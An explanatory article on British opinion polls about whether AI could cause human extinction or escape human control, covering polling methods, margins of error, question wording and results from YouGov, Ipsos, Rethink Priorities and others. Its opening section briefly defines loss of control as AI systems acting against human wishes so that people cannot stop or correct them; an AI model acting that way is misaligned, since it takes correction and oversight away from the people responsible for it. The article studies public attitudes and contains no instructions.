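# What polls show about British belief that AI could cause human extinction or escape human control

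## What the polls ask and how they are carried out

Since 2023, British polling companies, including YouGov, Ipsos, Public First and Opinium, have repeatedly asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, cause harm on a vast scale or escape human control. The results are hard to compare. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review centred on American and British surveys, warned that findings on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when.

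### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all human beings. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to and including extinction. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has listed several routes to such harm, including the use of AI to create unusually deadly bioweapons. Such a weapon might kill millions and still leave most of humanity alive. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. This worry is usually about superintelligent AI, which would be far more intelligent than the smartest human beings.

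These outcomes overlap, but any of them could happen without the others. Terrorists might use a perfectly obedient AI system to make a pathogen that kills everybody, which would be extinction without loss of control. AI systems might also escape human control and leave people alive but powerless. So a respondent can say yes to a question about one outcome and no to a question about another without contradiction. Respondents asked about "a threat to humanity" have to decide for themselves which outcome it means. Public First, a research agency, treated AI-made bioweapons and superintelligent AI separately in its British polling.

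Experts disagree about these risks, partly because there are no past cases to count and nobody has yet built the systems in question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them gave 5% or more. That wording combines extinction with something close to loss of control, so the 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that framing the question this way promotes the idea of a threat to human existence. Other critics think speculation about the future draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

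### Why pollsters turned to the subject in 2023

Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* complains that warnings of doom have grown deafening since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public at the end of 2022. The most influential warning was a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that the statement was short because people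 found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the signatories wanted to open up discussion.

The sentence contains no probability. A person who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely could still sign it, or tell a pollster that they agree with it, if they thought the stakes were enormous. It also does not mention loss of control or how extinction would happen.

British pollsters responded within days. YouGov (2023) presented its June results as a follow-up to ChatGPT, the statement and the reply of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who said he wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". YouGov had already asked Britons about AI as a cause of extinction in 2016 and February 2022, and those polls provide a baseline from before the alarm. The company returned to the subject when Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit that autumn.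 *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, also by YouGov, reports that warnings again filled the media that week. Pollsters tend to ask about the subject when it is in the news, which may affect some of the answers.

### From panel to published table

Most British opinion polls now run online, usually with respondents from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company recruits panel members through advertising and partnerships with websites, accepts any adult, and rewards members with points that they can eventually exchange for a small amount of money. New members give their age, gender, education and other details before they take any surveys.

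The pollster chooses which members to invite to each poll, so that the group resembles the adult population, and nobody else can open the questionnaire. The British Polling Council's *FAQs About Polling* treats this control as more important than the exact method of selection. A vote on a newspaper's website lacks it, because anybody can take part. To keep the sample similar to the population, the pollster sets quotas, which are targets for the number of respondents of each kind. The Food Standards Agency, which uses this method for a consumer survey, takes its quotas from the 2021 census and collects responses until each group is full. For a weekly voting intention poll of just over 2,000 people, YouGov sets quotas by age, gender, education, ethnicity, region, socio-economic grade and vote at the last general election.

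YouGov typically collects answers over one to five days. It then removes respondents who raced through the questions, contradicted themselves or kept giving the same answer to similar questions in a row.

The remaining sample never matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses, counting some people more than others. In an invented example, under-30s make up 20% of adults but only 100 of the 1,000 people in a sample. Each of those 100 then counts as two people, and each of the other 900 counts as about 0.89 of a person, so that under-30s make up 20% of the weighted sample. In practice, pollsters balance several characteristics at once. The target proportions come from the census, large surveys with random samples and election results, according to the Reuters Institute's *YouGov research methods*.

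Weighting cannot correct an imbalance in a trait the pollster does not weight by. In polls about AI, the obvious example is ease with technology. People who join an online panel may be more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and schooling, and weighting by age or education would not remove that difference. YouGov replies that internet use is now so common that people with and without access hold mostly indistinguishable views. That is a reasonable answer for polls about politics in general, but it is less convincing for polls about a computer technology.

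Some polls sample Great Britain and others the whole United Kingdom. Many pollsters leave out Northern Ireland because its political system differs, and the British Polling Council does not object as long as they disclose it. Leaving it out hardly affects results on AI, because Northern Ireland has under 3% of the UK's population. Even if opinion there differed from Great Britain's by 20 points, including it would move the national figure by about half a point.

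The British Polling Council is a pollsters' association that sets disclosure rules for its members. Under its *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, a member that publishes a poll must state the client, the dates of interviewing, the method, the population the sample represents, the sample's size and coverage, and the percentages behind its conclusions. Within two working days it must also post fuller tables or supply them on request. These give the exact questions in the order respondents saw them, every response option, and the number of respondents before and after weighting. A YouGov (2022) table on human extinction, for instance, reports 1,747 adults in Great Britain and splits them by past vote, gender, age, social grade and region. Without such tables, readers often could not tell whether two headlines about AI rest on the same question. The rules only ensure openness, and the Council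 forbids members to present membership as a sign of quality.

### Who pays

Polling companies sometimes pay for surveys themselves to get publicity, as YouGov does when its editorial staff write and publish one. A company benefits from this only if it becomes known for accuracy, so it has some reason to ask fair questions, though it also has a reason to ask newsworthy ones.

Other polls are carried out for clients. YouGov runs its voting-intention series for the *Times* and Sky, and think tanks commission polls to support a case about policy. For example, the poll in Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* supported the argument that Britain must build public trust to lead in adopting AI. Campaign groups have a more obvious interest in the results. The British Polling Council says in its answers to common questions that pressure groups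 often commission polls to "prove" that the majority is on their side, and that even fairly worded questions in these polls may cover only one aspect of an issue.

YouGov's clients decide whether and how to publish their results, so a client can withhold an unwelcome poll altogether. If a client publishes only part of a poll, the pollster must release unpublished findings that bear on the published topics, cast doubt on the published results, or come from questions whose order affected those results. A sponsor's interest is therefore a reason to check the wording and the neighbouring questions, but it does not by itself show that the figure is wrong.

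### The margin of error

Pollsters usually attach a margin of error to their figures: the range within which chance in sampling alone would usually move a result. At 95% confidence the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. Take n = 2,000 and p = 0.5. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25, dividing by 2,000 gives 0.000125, the square root of that is about 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 respondents the margin is 3.1 points, which agrees with the example in the British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023): if half the country holds a view, a random sample of 1,000 will show between 47% and 53% holding it 95% of the time. Doubling the sample does not halve the margin. The margin also shrinks as p moves away from a half, so for an answer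 that 10% give in a sample of 2,000 it is only 1.3 points.

The margin of error is wider when comparing two polls, because chance affects both. Sturgis and Kuha (2018), in *‘New poll suggests…’*, put it at 4.4 points for two samples of 1,000 with results near 50%. They also pointed out that the formula is meant for simple random samples, which commercial British polls are not. Weighting usually widens the true margin. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 UK adults that deliberately over-recruited some small groups, has a stated margin of 2.7 points after weighting, compared with 1.8 from the simple formula.

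A margin of error is harder to justify for an opt-in panel, because the formula assumes that participants were chosen at random. Any margin must rest on modelling assumptions, as Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* explains. *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), from AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, cautions that such assumptions may be difficult to validate. The formula also leaves out panel bias, a lasting difference between the people who join and answer and the people who do not, and a larger sample does not remove it.

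Elections give some idea of the size of these other errors. The British Polling Council requires voting polls to state that, based on recent general elections, there is a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support lies within 4 points of the estimate. For a sample of 2,000, the formula for sampling error gives less than 2 points at the same 90% confidence. The council's *The 2024 General Election* (2024) records that polls overstated Labour's share that year. Polls about extinction from AI cannot be checked against an election result, so their bias could be larger or smaller than that of voting polls.

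Opt-in online panels can also include fraudulent respondents. In his talk *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026), an American pollster and critic of these panels, cited YouGov's finding that such respondents had shifted the key result of a 2024 British survey for the Bible Society by a few points. He also cited two studies of Prolific, a platform that supplies paid survey-takers, which found that 4.4% and 6% of responses were AI-generated. A few points of false answers matter much more for a result below 10% than for one near 75%. YouGov responds that every method has biases, noting that telephone pollsters typically reach fewer than 10% of the people they try.

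The formula takes the question as given, too, and has no term for what another wording would have produced.

### Five forms of question

Nearly every British poll on the subject uses one or more of five forms. The examples here are invented.

- A list question offers several causes of extinction and asks respondents to pick a limited number. "Which two of these are most likely to wipe out humanity: nuclear war, an asteroid, AI, a pandemic?"
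- An open question offers no options, and respondents answer in their own words. "What do you think could bring the human race to an end?"
- A likelihood question asks how probable or realistic an outcome is. "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?"
- A concern question asks how worried a respondent is about an outcome, whatever its probability. "How worried are you that people could lose control of AI?"
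- An agreement question shows a statement and asks whether respondents agree with it. "Do you agree or disagree that AI endangers the survival of humanity?"

List and open questions produce a ranking of causes. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked respondents to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They acknowledged that the answers do not show how likely respondents thought each was. Someone who writes "AI" may think extinction from any cause is almost impossible.

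Likelihood and concern are also separate measures. Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may worry about it a lot, while someone who puts it at 30% may not worry because it seems far off. Pollsters sometimes use the answer to one question to decide who is asked the other. In one of its American polls, YouGov asked about concern only among people who had not already called extinction from AI impossible, so the percentages for that question describe only those people.

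When a poll asks people whether they agree with a statement, what their answers show depends on exactly what the statement claims. Public First, for example, used the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so people who agreed were expressing a view about priorities.

How pollsters treat "don't know" answers can change a headline. The British Polling Council's guide for journalists gives the example of a poll in which 60% of those with a view agree. If 30% of the whole sample said "don't know", only 42% of all respondents agreed.

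Across these forms, the headline figures from British polls since the start of 2023 range from 9%, who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction, to 75%, who told YouGov in December 2025 that they were concerned AI could eventually threaten humanity.

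## What Britons name as the likeliest causes of human extinction

The lowest British figures on AI and extinction come from polls that ask people to name likely causes. YouGov has asked people to choose from a list since 2016, and Rethink Priorities, an American research non-profit, asked them to answer in their own words in 2024. The answers show how AI ranks against older fears such as nuclear war, and whether people think of it at all.

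### YouGov's list

In January 2022, YouGov showed 1,747 adults in Great Britain a list and asked them to choose up to three things they thought "most likely to cause human extinction" (*Survey Results*, 2022). The options were nuclear war, global warming or climate change, a pandemic, a meteor or asteroid, an extreme seismic event (a volcano or tsunami), the bees dying out, a solar flare, a religious apocalypse, robots or artificial intelligence, and an alien invasion. Respondents could also answer "other" or "don't know".

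Clive Field, who catalogues surveys for the website British Religion in Numbers, has entries for several of these polls, presumably because one of the options is a religious apocalypse. His entry *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* records that YouGov interviewed 1,581 adults on 11 and 12 September 2016. *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency* gives a sample of 2,076 for the poll of 31 May and 1 June 2023. His keywords for 2023 include a zombie apocalypse, which was not on the list in January 2022. Zombies were also an option in 2016, but they tied with aliens for last place on 2%, according to YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most*, so their inclusion can hardly have altered AI's share.

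The main results were:

| Cause | September 2016 | January 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| Adults polled | 1,581 | 1,747 | 2,076 |

In January 2022, the share of Britons who named AI as a likely cause of human extinction was the same as for solar flares and two percentage points higher than for a religious apocalypse. By June 2023, AI had moved well up the list. It was level with the loss of bees and three points behind asteroids, though more than three times as many people still chose nuclear war.

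In January 2022, just before showing respondents the list, YouGov asked them whether extinction was more likely to come from technology or from an environmental cause, and gave artificial intelligence and nuclear weaponry as examples of technology. Respondents chose environmental causes by 51% to 27%. Because this question had already mentioned AI, forgetting about it does not explain why only 7% then chose it from the list.

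Many respondents chose fewer than the three causes allowed, which reduces the effect of the limit. The percentages for all the causes in January 2022 add up to 203, so the average respondent chose about two, or about 2.4 excluding the 14% who said "don't know". Many people who did not choose AI could therefore have added it. But the limit does exclude anyone who thinks AI is a serious danger and ranks it fourth, so the share who think AI could cause extinction may be higher than the share who chose it.

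The figure is also not a minimum for the share who expect extinction. In the same poll, 23% said that humans would never die out, but only 14% answered "don't know" to the list of causes. At least 9% of the sample therefore named a likely cause of extinction despite saying it would never happen. They were presumably answering hypothetically, choosing what would cause extinction if it did happen.

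### Was the rise more than chance?

The margin of error for a change between two polls combines the sampling error of both:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the rise in AI's share, p₁ is 0.07 and n₁ is 1,747, while p₂ is 0.17 and n₂ is 2,076. The two terms under the root are 0.0000373 and 0.0000680, which add up to 0.0001053. The square root of that sum is about 0.0103, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

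The rise was 10 points, though it could have been as small as 9 before rounding. Weighting makes the true margin of error wider than the formula gives, but it would have to be nearly five times wider for chance to be a plausible explanation. Panel bias is not a good explanation either, because YouGov used its own panel each time. Any lasting difference between its members and other Britons should have shifted both figures in the same direction and mostly cancelled out.

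The earlier change, from 5% in 2016 to 7% in January 2022, is much less certain. The same formula gives a margin of error of 1.6 points, and the unrounded difference could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points. The safest reading is that AI's share hardly changed in those five years.

More people did choose AI in June 2023, but it is harder to say whether they had changed their minds for good, because YouGov began its fieldwork the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, when the story was all over the news. Answers to the list question are known to shift sharply with the news. YouGov repeated the question shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the share choosing nuclear war had risen to 61%, from 43% in January. The invasion had made people think about nuclear weapons but had taught them nothing new about what the weapons can do. The shares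 for the other causes had barely changed, apparently including AI, for which YouGov's 2023 article also gives 7% in February 2022.

Nuclear war was still at 55% in June 2023, so a rise prompted by news can last more than a few weeks. But the fighting in Ukraine was still going on and kept drawing attention to the subject. Interest in a one-sentence statement might fade faster.

YouGov has asked the question again since. Field, in *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, lists a poll of 2,225 adults on 20 and 21 January 2025. Anti-nuclear campaigners publicised it. CND's *A wake up call for the world* (2025), from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reports that 62% chose nuclear war, "an increase of 19% since 2022". The increase is 19 percentage points, and it depends on taking January 2022 as the starting point. Measured from the poll that YouGov took after the invasion, it is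 a single point. Shawcroft, in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, written for CND's London branch, rounds the result up to "two thirds". Neither article gives the share for AI, which is the number that would show whether the 17% outlasted the headlines of 2023. (YouGov also put the list to Americans in August 2025, as YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records.)

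### Lifetime risk and contingency plans

The people who newly chose AI in 2023 do not seem to have become more afraid of extinction in general. YouGov also asks how likely "a human extinction event" is in the respondent's lifetime. In January 2022, 2% said very likely and 7% somewhat likely, while 79% thought it unlikely. In June 2023, YouGov found that the share who thought it likely was still between 9% and 11%. That share should have risen by several points if most of the people who newly chose AI had become convinced that it would kill everyone within a few decades. They had probably changed their minds about the likeliest cause of extinction but still did not expect it in their lifetimes.

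Even 9% may overstate how many people expect everyone to die. In the January 2022 poll, only 3% chose less than 100 years when asked how long humanity had left. Few adults will live for another century, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The 27% who said they did not know may explain part of the gap. Some respondents may also have taken "extinction event", which YouGov did not define, to mean an enormous disaster with survivors.

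Support for government preparation did rise. YouGov asks whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each of the same threats. For robots and artificial intelligence, the share saying yes rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 64% in June 2023. That put AI level with volcanoes and tsunamis (64%) and just ahead of meteorites (62%), but well behind climate change (82%), pandemics (87%) and nuclear threats (88%).

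Britons' support for government planning against AI rose by 21 points between January 2022 and June 2023. Some of this reflected a general mood, as support for planning against meteorites also rose by 5 points, and support for planning against volcanoes and tsunamis rose by 3. But support for planning against AI had begun to grow well before ChatGPT. YouGov noted in 2022 that it had risen by 16 points since 2016, the biggest change for any threat, while the share of people who saw AI as a leading cause of extinction had barely risen.

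The 64% who wanted plans for AI do not necessarily believe that it could end humanity. Respondents can say yes to every threat, and supporting plans requires nothing of them. In January 2022, 72% wanted plans for the bees dying out, although only 16% had chosen this as a likely cause of extinction. One in five wanted plans for a religious apocalypse and 15% for an alien invasion. The word "threats" is also broad, so someone worried about fraud or unemployment could reasonably want the government to prepare for AI. Wanting the government to make plans does not imply confidence in it either. In a separate YouGov study from 2023, 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

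### Rethink Priorities' open question

Listing AI as a possible answer suggests it to people who might never have thought of it. To find out how many would name AI unprompted, Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities ran a survey between 31 July and 2 August 2024 in which respondents had to fill in three blanks with the most likely causes of human extinction over the next 100 years.

The researchers recruited adults living in Great Britain through Prolific and paid them £0.30 for a survey of about two minutes. Participants learned the topic only after entering the survey, so people with a special interest in the end of the world could not seek it out. Of the 1,496 who started, the researchers removed 4 who failed an attention check, 35 who lived in Northern Ireland and 5 who gave nonsensical or blank answers. They weighted the remaining 1,452 by age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and vote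 at the 2024 general election.

To turn thousands of short answers into percentages, Elsey and Moss drew up 18 categories of risk from a pilot study and earlier research, plus one for other answers and one for gibberish. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini assigned each distinct answer to a category and rated how well it fitted. In a second pass, the model was given the answer again with the definition of the chosen category and checked whether the choice was right. A human coder then reviewed all the answers, sorted by category and by the model's confidence, and confirmed or corrected their categories. Elsey and Moss used this manual check because they had not formally measured the model's accuracy, though they thought its work very good.

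In total, 9% of respondents, or about 130 people, named AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids with 25%. Natural disasters had 10%, too close to AI's figure to tell which ranks higher. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 1.5 points for the 9% figure. Elsey and Moss calculated their own intervals, which allow for weighting.

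The results depend partly on how the researchers defined the categories. They counted an answer as AI if it mentioned AI, artificial intelligence or robots. They put "technology" on its own in a separate category, though some people who wrote it may have been thinking of AI. Someone who wrote "war" while picturing autonomous drones would have counted under war. The effect is clearest for nuclear weapons, where the figure was 42%, lower than YouGov's 55%. Many people simply wrote "war", and when Elsey and Moss merged war with weapons of mass destruction, the total was 75%.

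Elsey and Moss's question also differs from YouGov's in setting a 100-year limit. This should lower the share naming any cause that people regard as remote, including AI among those who expect it to become dangerous only in the 2200s, but respondents may not have taken much notice of the limit. A quarter named asteroids and other cosmic events, a somewhat broader category that includes solar flares, compared with the 20% who chose a meteor or asteroid from YouGov's list in 2023. The survey also asked for three causes, even from people who thought fewer were worth listing. If the 3% from YouGov's January 2022 poll is any guide, nearly everyone who answered named events that they did not expect within the century.

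In YouGov's poll, 17% chose AI from a list, but only 9% of Elsey and Moss's respondents wrote it down. This 8-point gap is well outside the sampling margin of 2.2 points for two polls of this size. The number of answers each person gave cannot explain why AI was lower in Elsey and Moss's poll. About nine in ten of their respondents named exactly three causes, whereas YouGov's seem to have chosen about two. More answers per person should produce higher percentages, as they did for climate change, which was named by 58% of Elsey and Moss's respondents and chosen by 38% of YouGov's.

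Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations and call both speculative. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list makes it a respectable answer. The first seems more likely, because the respondents were typing into an online form for 30 pence, with no interviewer present, and so probably had little fear of looking silly. Timing may also matter, because YouGov polled in the week of the Center for AI Safety's statement and Elsey and Moss polled 14 months later, when the statement was no longer news. A fair test would split one sample at random and ask each half one of the two questions on the same day.

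Their figure at least resembles results from other countries. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, had asked Dutch and American respondents a similar open question, and about 11% of the Dutch and 7% of the Americans mentioned AI.

People who had voted for Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. Elsey and Moss urge caution, suggesting that Reform voters had room to name AI because they were much less likely to write "climate change". Similarly, in YouGov's January 2022 poll, 9% of people who had voted to leave the European Union chose AI, compared with 5% of those who had voted to remain, while 31% and 58% chose climate change. Elsey and Moss's explanation is weaker for that poll, because respondents could choose up to three causes and often chose fewer. But Leave voters were, if anything, slightly less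 keen than Remain voters on government plans for AI (40% against 44%), so it would be rash to conclude that the British right is especially afraid of AI.

An open question like this measures salience well, meaning how readily a subject comes to mind without prompting. By that standard, AI was a minority concern in 2024 but no longer an eccentric one. The 9% figure does not show how many Britons would take the danger seriously if asked about it directly. Respondents could also give only three answers, so the figure excludes anyone who would have named AI fourth.

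### What comes to mind when the subject is AI

In 2023, YouGov also tested twice whether AI makes Britons think of extinction, by asking what they think of first when the topic comes up. In May, 17% thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought of its effect on everyday matters such as jobs and society. In the autumn, around the time of the AI Safety Summit, the figures were 18% and 50%.

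The 17% here and the 17% who chose AI from the list of causes that June come from questions that measure different things, and the two groups need not be the same people. Someone may think first of their job when AI comes up and still consider AI one of the three most likely causes of human extinction.

Between May and autumn, the share of people whose first thought was humanity's survival rose by one point, which is too small to distinguish from no change in a poll of ordinary size. Those six months included the Center for AI Safety's statement and the run-up to the summit. This casts some doubt on the idea that the statement alone produced the jump in YouGov's list question. That jump is measured from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and much of it may have happened before the statement came out.

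Many of these opinions probably rest on little knowledge. In the autumn poll, only 7% said they had a great deal of understanding of what AI is, and roughly half said they had little or none.

More recently, between 15 and 30 April 2026, YouGov used an AI chatbot to interview 1,263 UK adults. The chatbot asked them to imagine speaking to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, and suggested they might talk about their experiences, hopes and concerns. It then followed up on their replies, asking no more than 12 questions in each interview. YouGov's software sorted the responses into 14 themes. One it labelled "safety and catastrophic risk" came up in 26% of the interviews, compared with 53% for everyday productivity, 32% for misuse such as scams and deepfakes, and 31% for jobs and the economy.

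The 26% figure seems high for a subject that respondents raised without being shown a list, but the theme covers loss of human control, weaponisation and military use as well as risks to humanity's existence. Someone who disliked the idea of AI-guided missiles would count, although YouGov's commentary describes the whole group as fearing "a catastrophic ending". The percentage who mentioned extinction must be lower, and YouGov does not give it.

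The sample is a bigger problem. YouGov states that it was not nationally representative, because it consisted of panel members who had opted in to a chat with an AI interviewer. This excluded people who refuse to talk to chatbots, who may well include some of the most fearful, but people with strong views on AI may have been especially eager to take part. It is hard to say which effect was larger. YouGov also counted 1,964 mentions of the theme, or about six for each person who raised it, and took this as a sign that they had spent at least half the conversation on it. But the interviewer based its follow-up questions on people's previous answers, so a passing remark about killer robots could easily lead to several more exchanges on the subject. The share of people who raised the theme is therefore a better guide than the number of mentions.

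In another set of interviews from 2026, YouGov asked what impact respondents saw AI having on the UK over the next 10 years. The themes it reports are employment, trust in information, healthcare, military and security uses, culture, relationships, mental health and the environment, but not extinction. This is weak evidence that respondents were indifferent to extinction, because the chatbot opened by referring back to a poll question about taxing work done by AI, which would steer almost anyone towards jobs. The question also covered only the UK and the next decade, which gave respondents little reason to mention human extinction. YouGov attached no percentages to these themes, so a few people may have mentioned extinction without YouGov listing it as a theme.

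YouGov's daily poll question from October 2026, *From the following list, which do you consider to be the biggest* (2026), has the same problem of scope because it is about the biggest threat to the UK. Russia or a financial crisis could gravely threaten the UK without endangering humanity, so the answers do not belong in a series with those on extinction.

By the autumn of 2026, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity, according to an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had only cut down. People are not very reliable judges of why they change their habits, and the question supplied this reason for them. Still, it would be odd for so many to accept it if they had never heard the warnings.

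## How likely Britons think AI extinction is, and how worried they are

Pollsters have also asked Britons about AI on its own, rather than alongside risks such as nuclear war or an asteroid. In 2023, about one in five told Ipsos that AI was likely to lead to human extinction. In 2025, three in four told YouGov they were concerned that AI could threaten humanity. The results differ partly because a threat to humanity can fall well short of extinction, and partly because Ipsos asked what people expected, while YouGov asked how they felt about a possibility.

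### How likely people think extinction is

Between 14 and 20 September 2023, about six weeks before the AI Safety Summit, Ipsos asked 5,098 UK residents aged 16 and over how likely AI was to lead to the extinction of the human race. According to Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), 19% thought it likely and 54% unlikely. Another 18% answered "neither likely nor unlikely", and 9% did not know.

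The sample is better than those in most polls on this subject. Ipsos picks addresses at random and invites the people who live there to join its panel, rather than relying on volunteers, so every household has a known chance of selection. It gives tablets, free data and technical support to households that are not online, which partly addresses the worry that members of online panels are too comfortable with computers to have typical views on AI. But people can still decline to join, and someone who has spent a year or two answering surveys on a free tablet is no longer quite typical of the people online panels miss. Random selection also makes the margin of error easier to defend. For a result of 19% among 5,098 people, the simple formula gives a margin of 1.1 points.

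Answers of "neither likely nor unlikely" are hard to interpret. Some people who gave them may have meant that the chance was about even, which would make them more alarmed than most of the sample. Others probably had no view and chose the middle answer rather than say so. If only the people who took a side count, the share who thought extinction likely rises to 26%. A campaigner could also cite the 46% of the sample who did not call extinction unlikely. Both figures are correct, but they rely on a guess about what the undecided meant, so the safer summary is that 19% thought extinction likely and 54% thought it unlikely. Ipsos' key takeaways mention only the one in five who thought it likely, while the heading above the chart adds that most people disagreed.

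Ipsos published likelihood figures only for extinction, not for other outcomes such as mass unemployment, so it is unclear where extinction ranked among the things people expected from AI. The nearest comparison is a question about whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk. On that question, 52% thought it more of a risk to national security, 39% to UK society, 32% to the economy and 29% to themselves personally. All four shares are higher than the 19% who thought extinction likely. At least 33% of the sample therefore saw AI as more of a risk to national security but did not say extinction was likely.

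As Ipsos describes it, the question had no time limit, so respondents could answer "likely" even if they expected AI to cause human extinction thousands of years from now. YouGov's June 2023 poll suggests that many had a distant date in mind, because only 9% to 11% of its respondents thought human extinction from any cause was likely in their lifetime. That group should include anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within their lifetime. If the two polls are comparable, at least 8 percentage points of the 19% who answered "likely" in the Ipsos poll came from people who expected extinction after their own deaths. This estimate is rough, since the polls used different panels three months apart.

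Respondents may also interpret "likely" loosely. Taken literally, it means a chance of more than half, but someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of human extinction may feel that "unlikely" greatly understates the risk. Ipsos' single figure combines people who are nearly certain with those only mildly inclined to think extinction likely. A graded scale can separate them. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that Public First used one for Politico in September 2026, with options including "moderate", "significant" and "almost certain" risk.

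Men and people over 65 were more likely than others to call extinction unlikely. The quarter of respondents who said they knew at least a fair amount about AI were more likely than others both to call extinction likely and to call it unlikely. This suggests that fear of extinction doesn't come only from knowing too little about the technology. However, Ipsos asked people to rate their own knowledge. Men claimed at least a fair amount about twice as often as women (33% against 17%), and some of that difference may reflect confidence rather than knowledge. Of all respondents, 59% said they knew a little about AI, and 13% had heard of it but knew nothing about it.

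### Whether people think extinction is realistic

YouGov's daily question *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) sets a lower bar, asking only whether the possibility of AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The question is dated 10 September 2026. Clubic reports that two days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in protest at what he saw as out-of-control development.

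A prospect can be realistic without being likely. If a house has a 10% chance of flooding in the next 20 years, a buyer would be sensible to treat flooding as a realistic prospect and ask about insurance, while still expecting the house to stay dry. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% could consistently tell Ipsos that it is unlikely and YouGov that it is realistic.

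People who answer "realistic" are saying only that they take the possibility seriously. "Unrealistic" is a stronger answer than "unlikely" because it dismisses the idea as far-fetched. More people should therefore call extinction realistic than call it likely, even if opinion has not changed, so a difference between a result from YouGov's question and Ipsos' 19% should not be read as a change in belief since 2023.

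The phrase "ending all human life" rules out survivors more clearly than "human extinction event", the phrase in YouGov's older polls. But this question, like Ipsos', has no time limit, so people who think the danger is centuries away can still call it realistic.

### How concerned people are

In December 2025, 75% of UK adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. This included 29% who were very concerned and 45% who were somewhat concerned (the figures don't add up to 75% because of rounding). Another 20% were not very or not at all concerned, and about 5% gave no view.

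YouGov ran two polls for this research. On 4 December it asked 1,287 adults general questions about AI, and on 8 December it asked 1,187 adults about AI that takes actions. YouGov does not say which group answered the question about humanity, but the simple formula gives similar margins of error for both, 2.4 points for the larger sample and 2.5 for the smaller.

The wording matters much more, because it makes it very easy to express concern. The threat only has to be possible ("could"), it can be far in the future ("eventually"), and it does not have to kill anyone. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster in the 2200s, and that most of humanity would survive it, can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned. A respondent has to be more or less untroubled by the idea to say they are not concerned. The American series in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry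 about AI ending humanity* is narrower, since it covers only concern that AI will cause the end of humanity.

The 29% who were very concerned are a better guide than the full 75% to how many Britons find the thought seriously disturbing. Even some of that 29% may not have been thinking of extinction.

Other questions in the survey may have raised the figure. YouGov also asked about trust in AI, and reports those results first. 60% had little or no trust in AI to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would never trust it to act for them without their approval for each action. YouGov does not give the order of the questions, but if respondents had just gone through a list of things they would never trust AI to do, some may have been more suspicious of it when they reached the question about humanity.

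American evidence suggests that such an effect might be small. YouGov once repeated a question about AI ending the human race, this time without the earlier questions about a pause in AI development and with "impossible" added as an answer. Concern was almost identical. The test removed different questions in a different country, so it makes a large distortion in the British poll less likely but doesn't rule it out.

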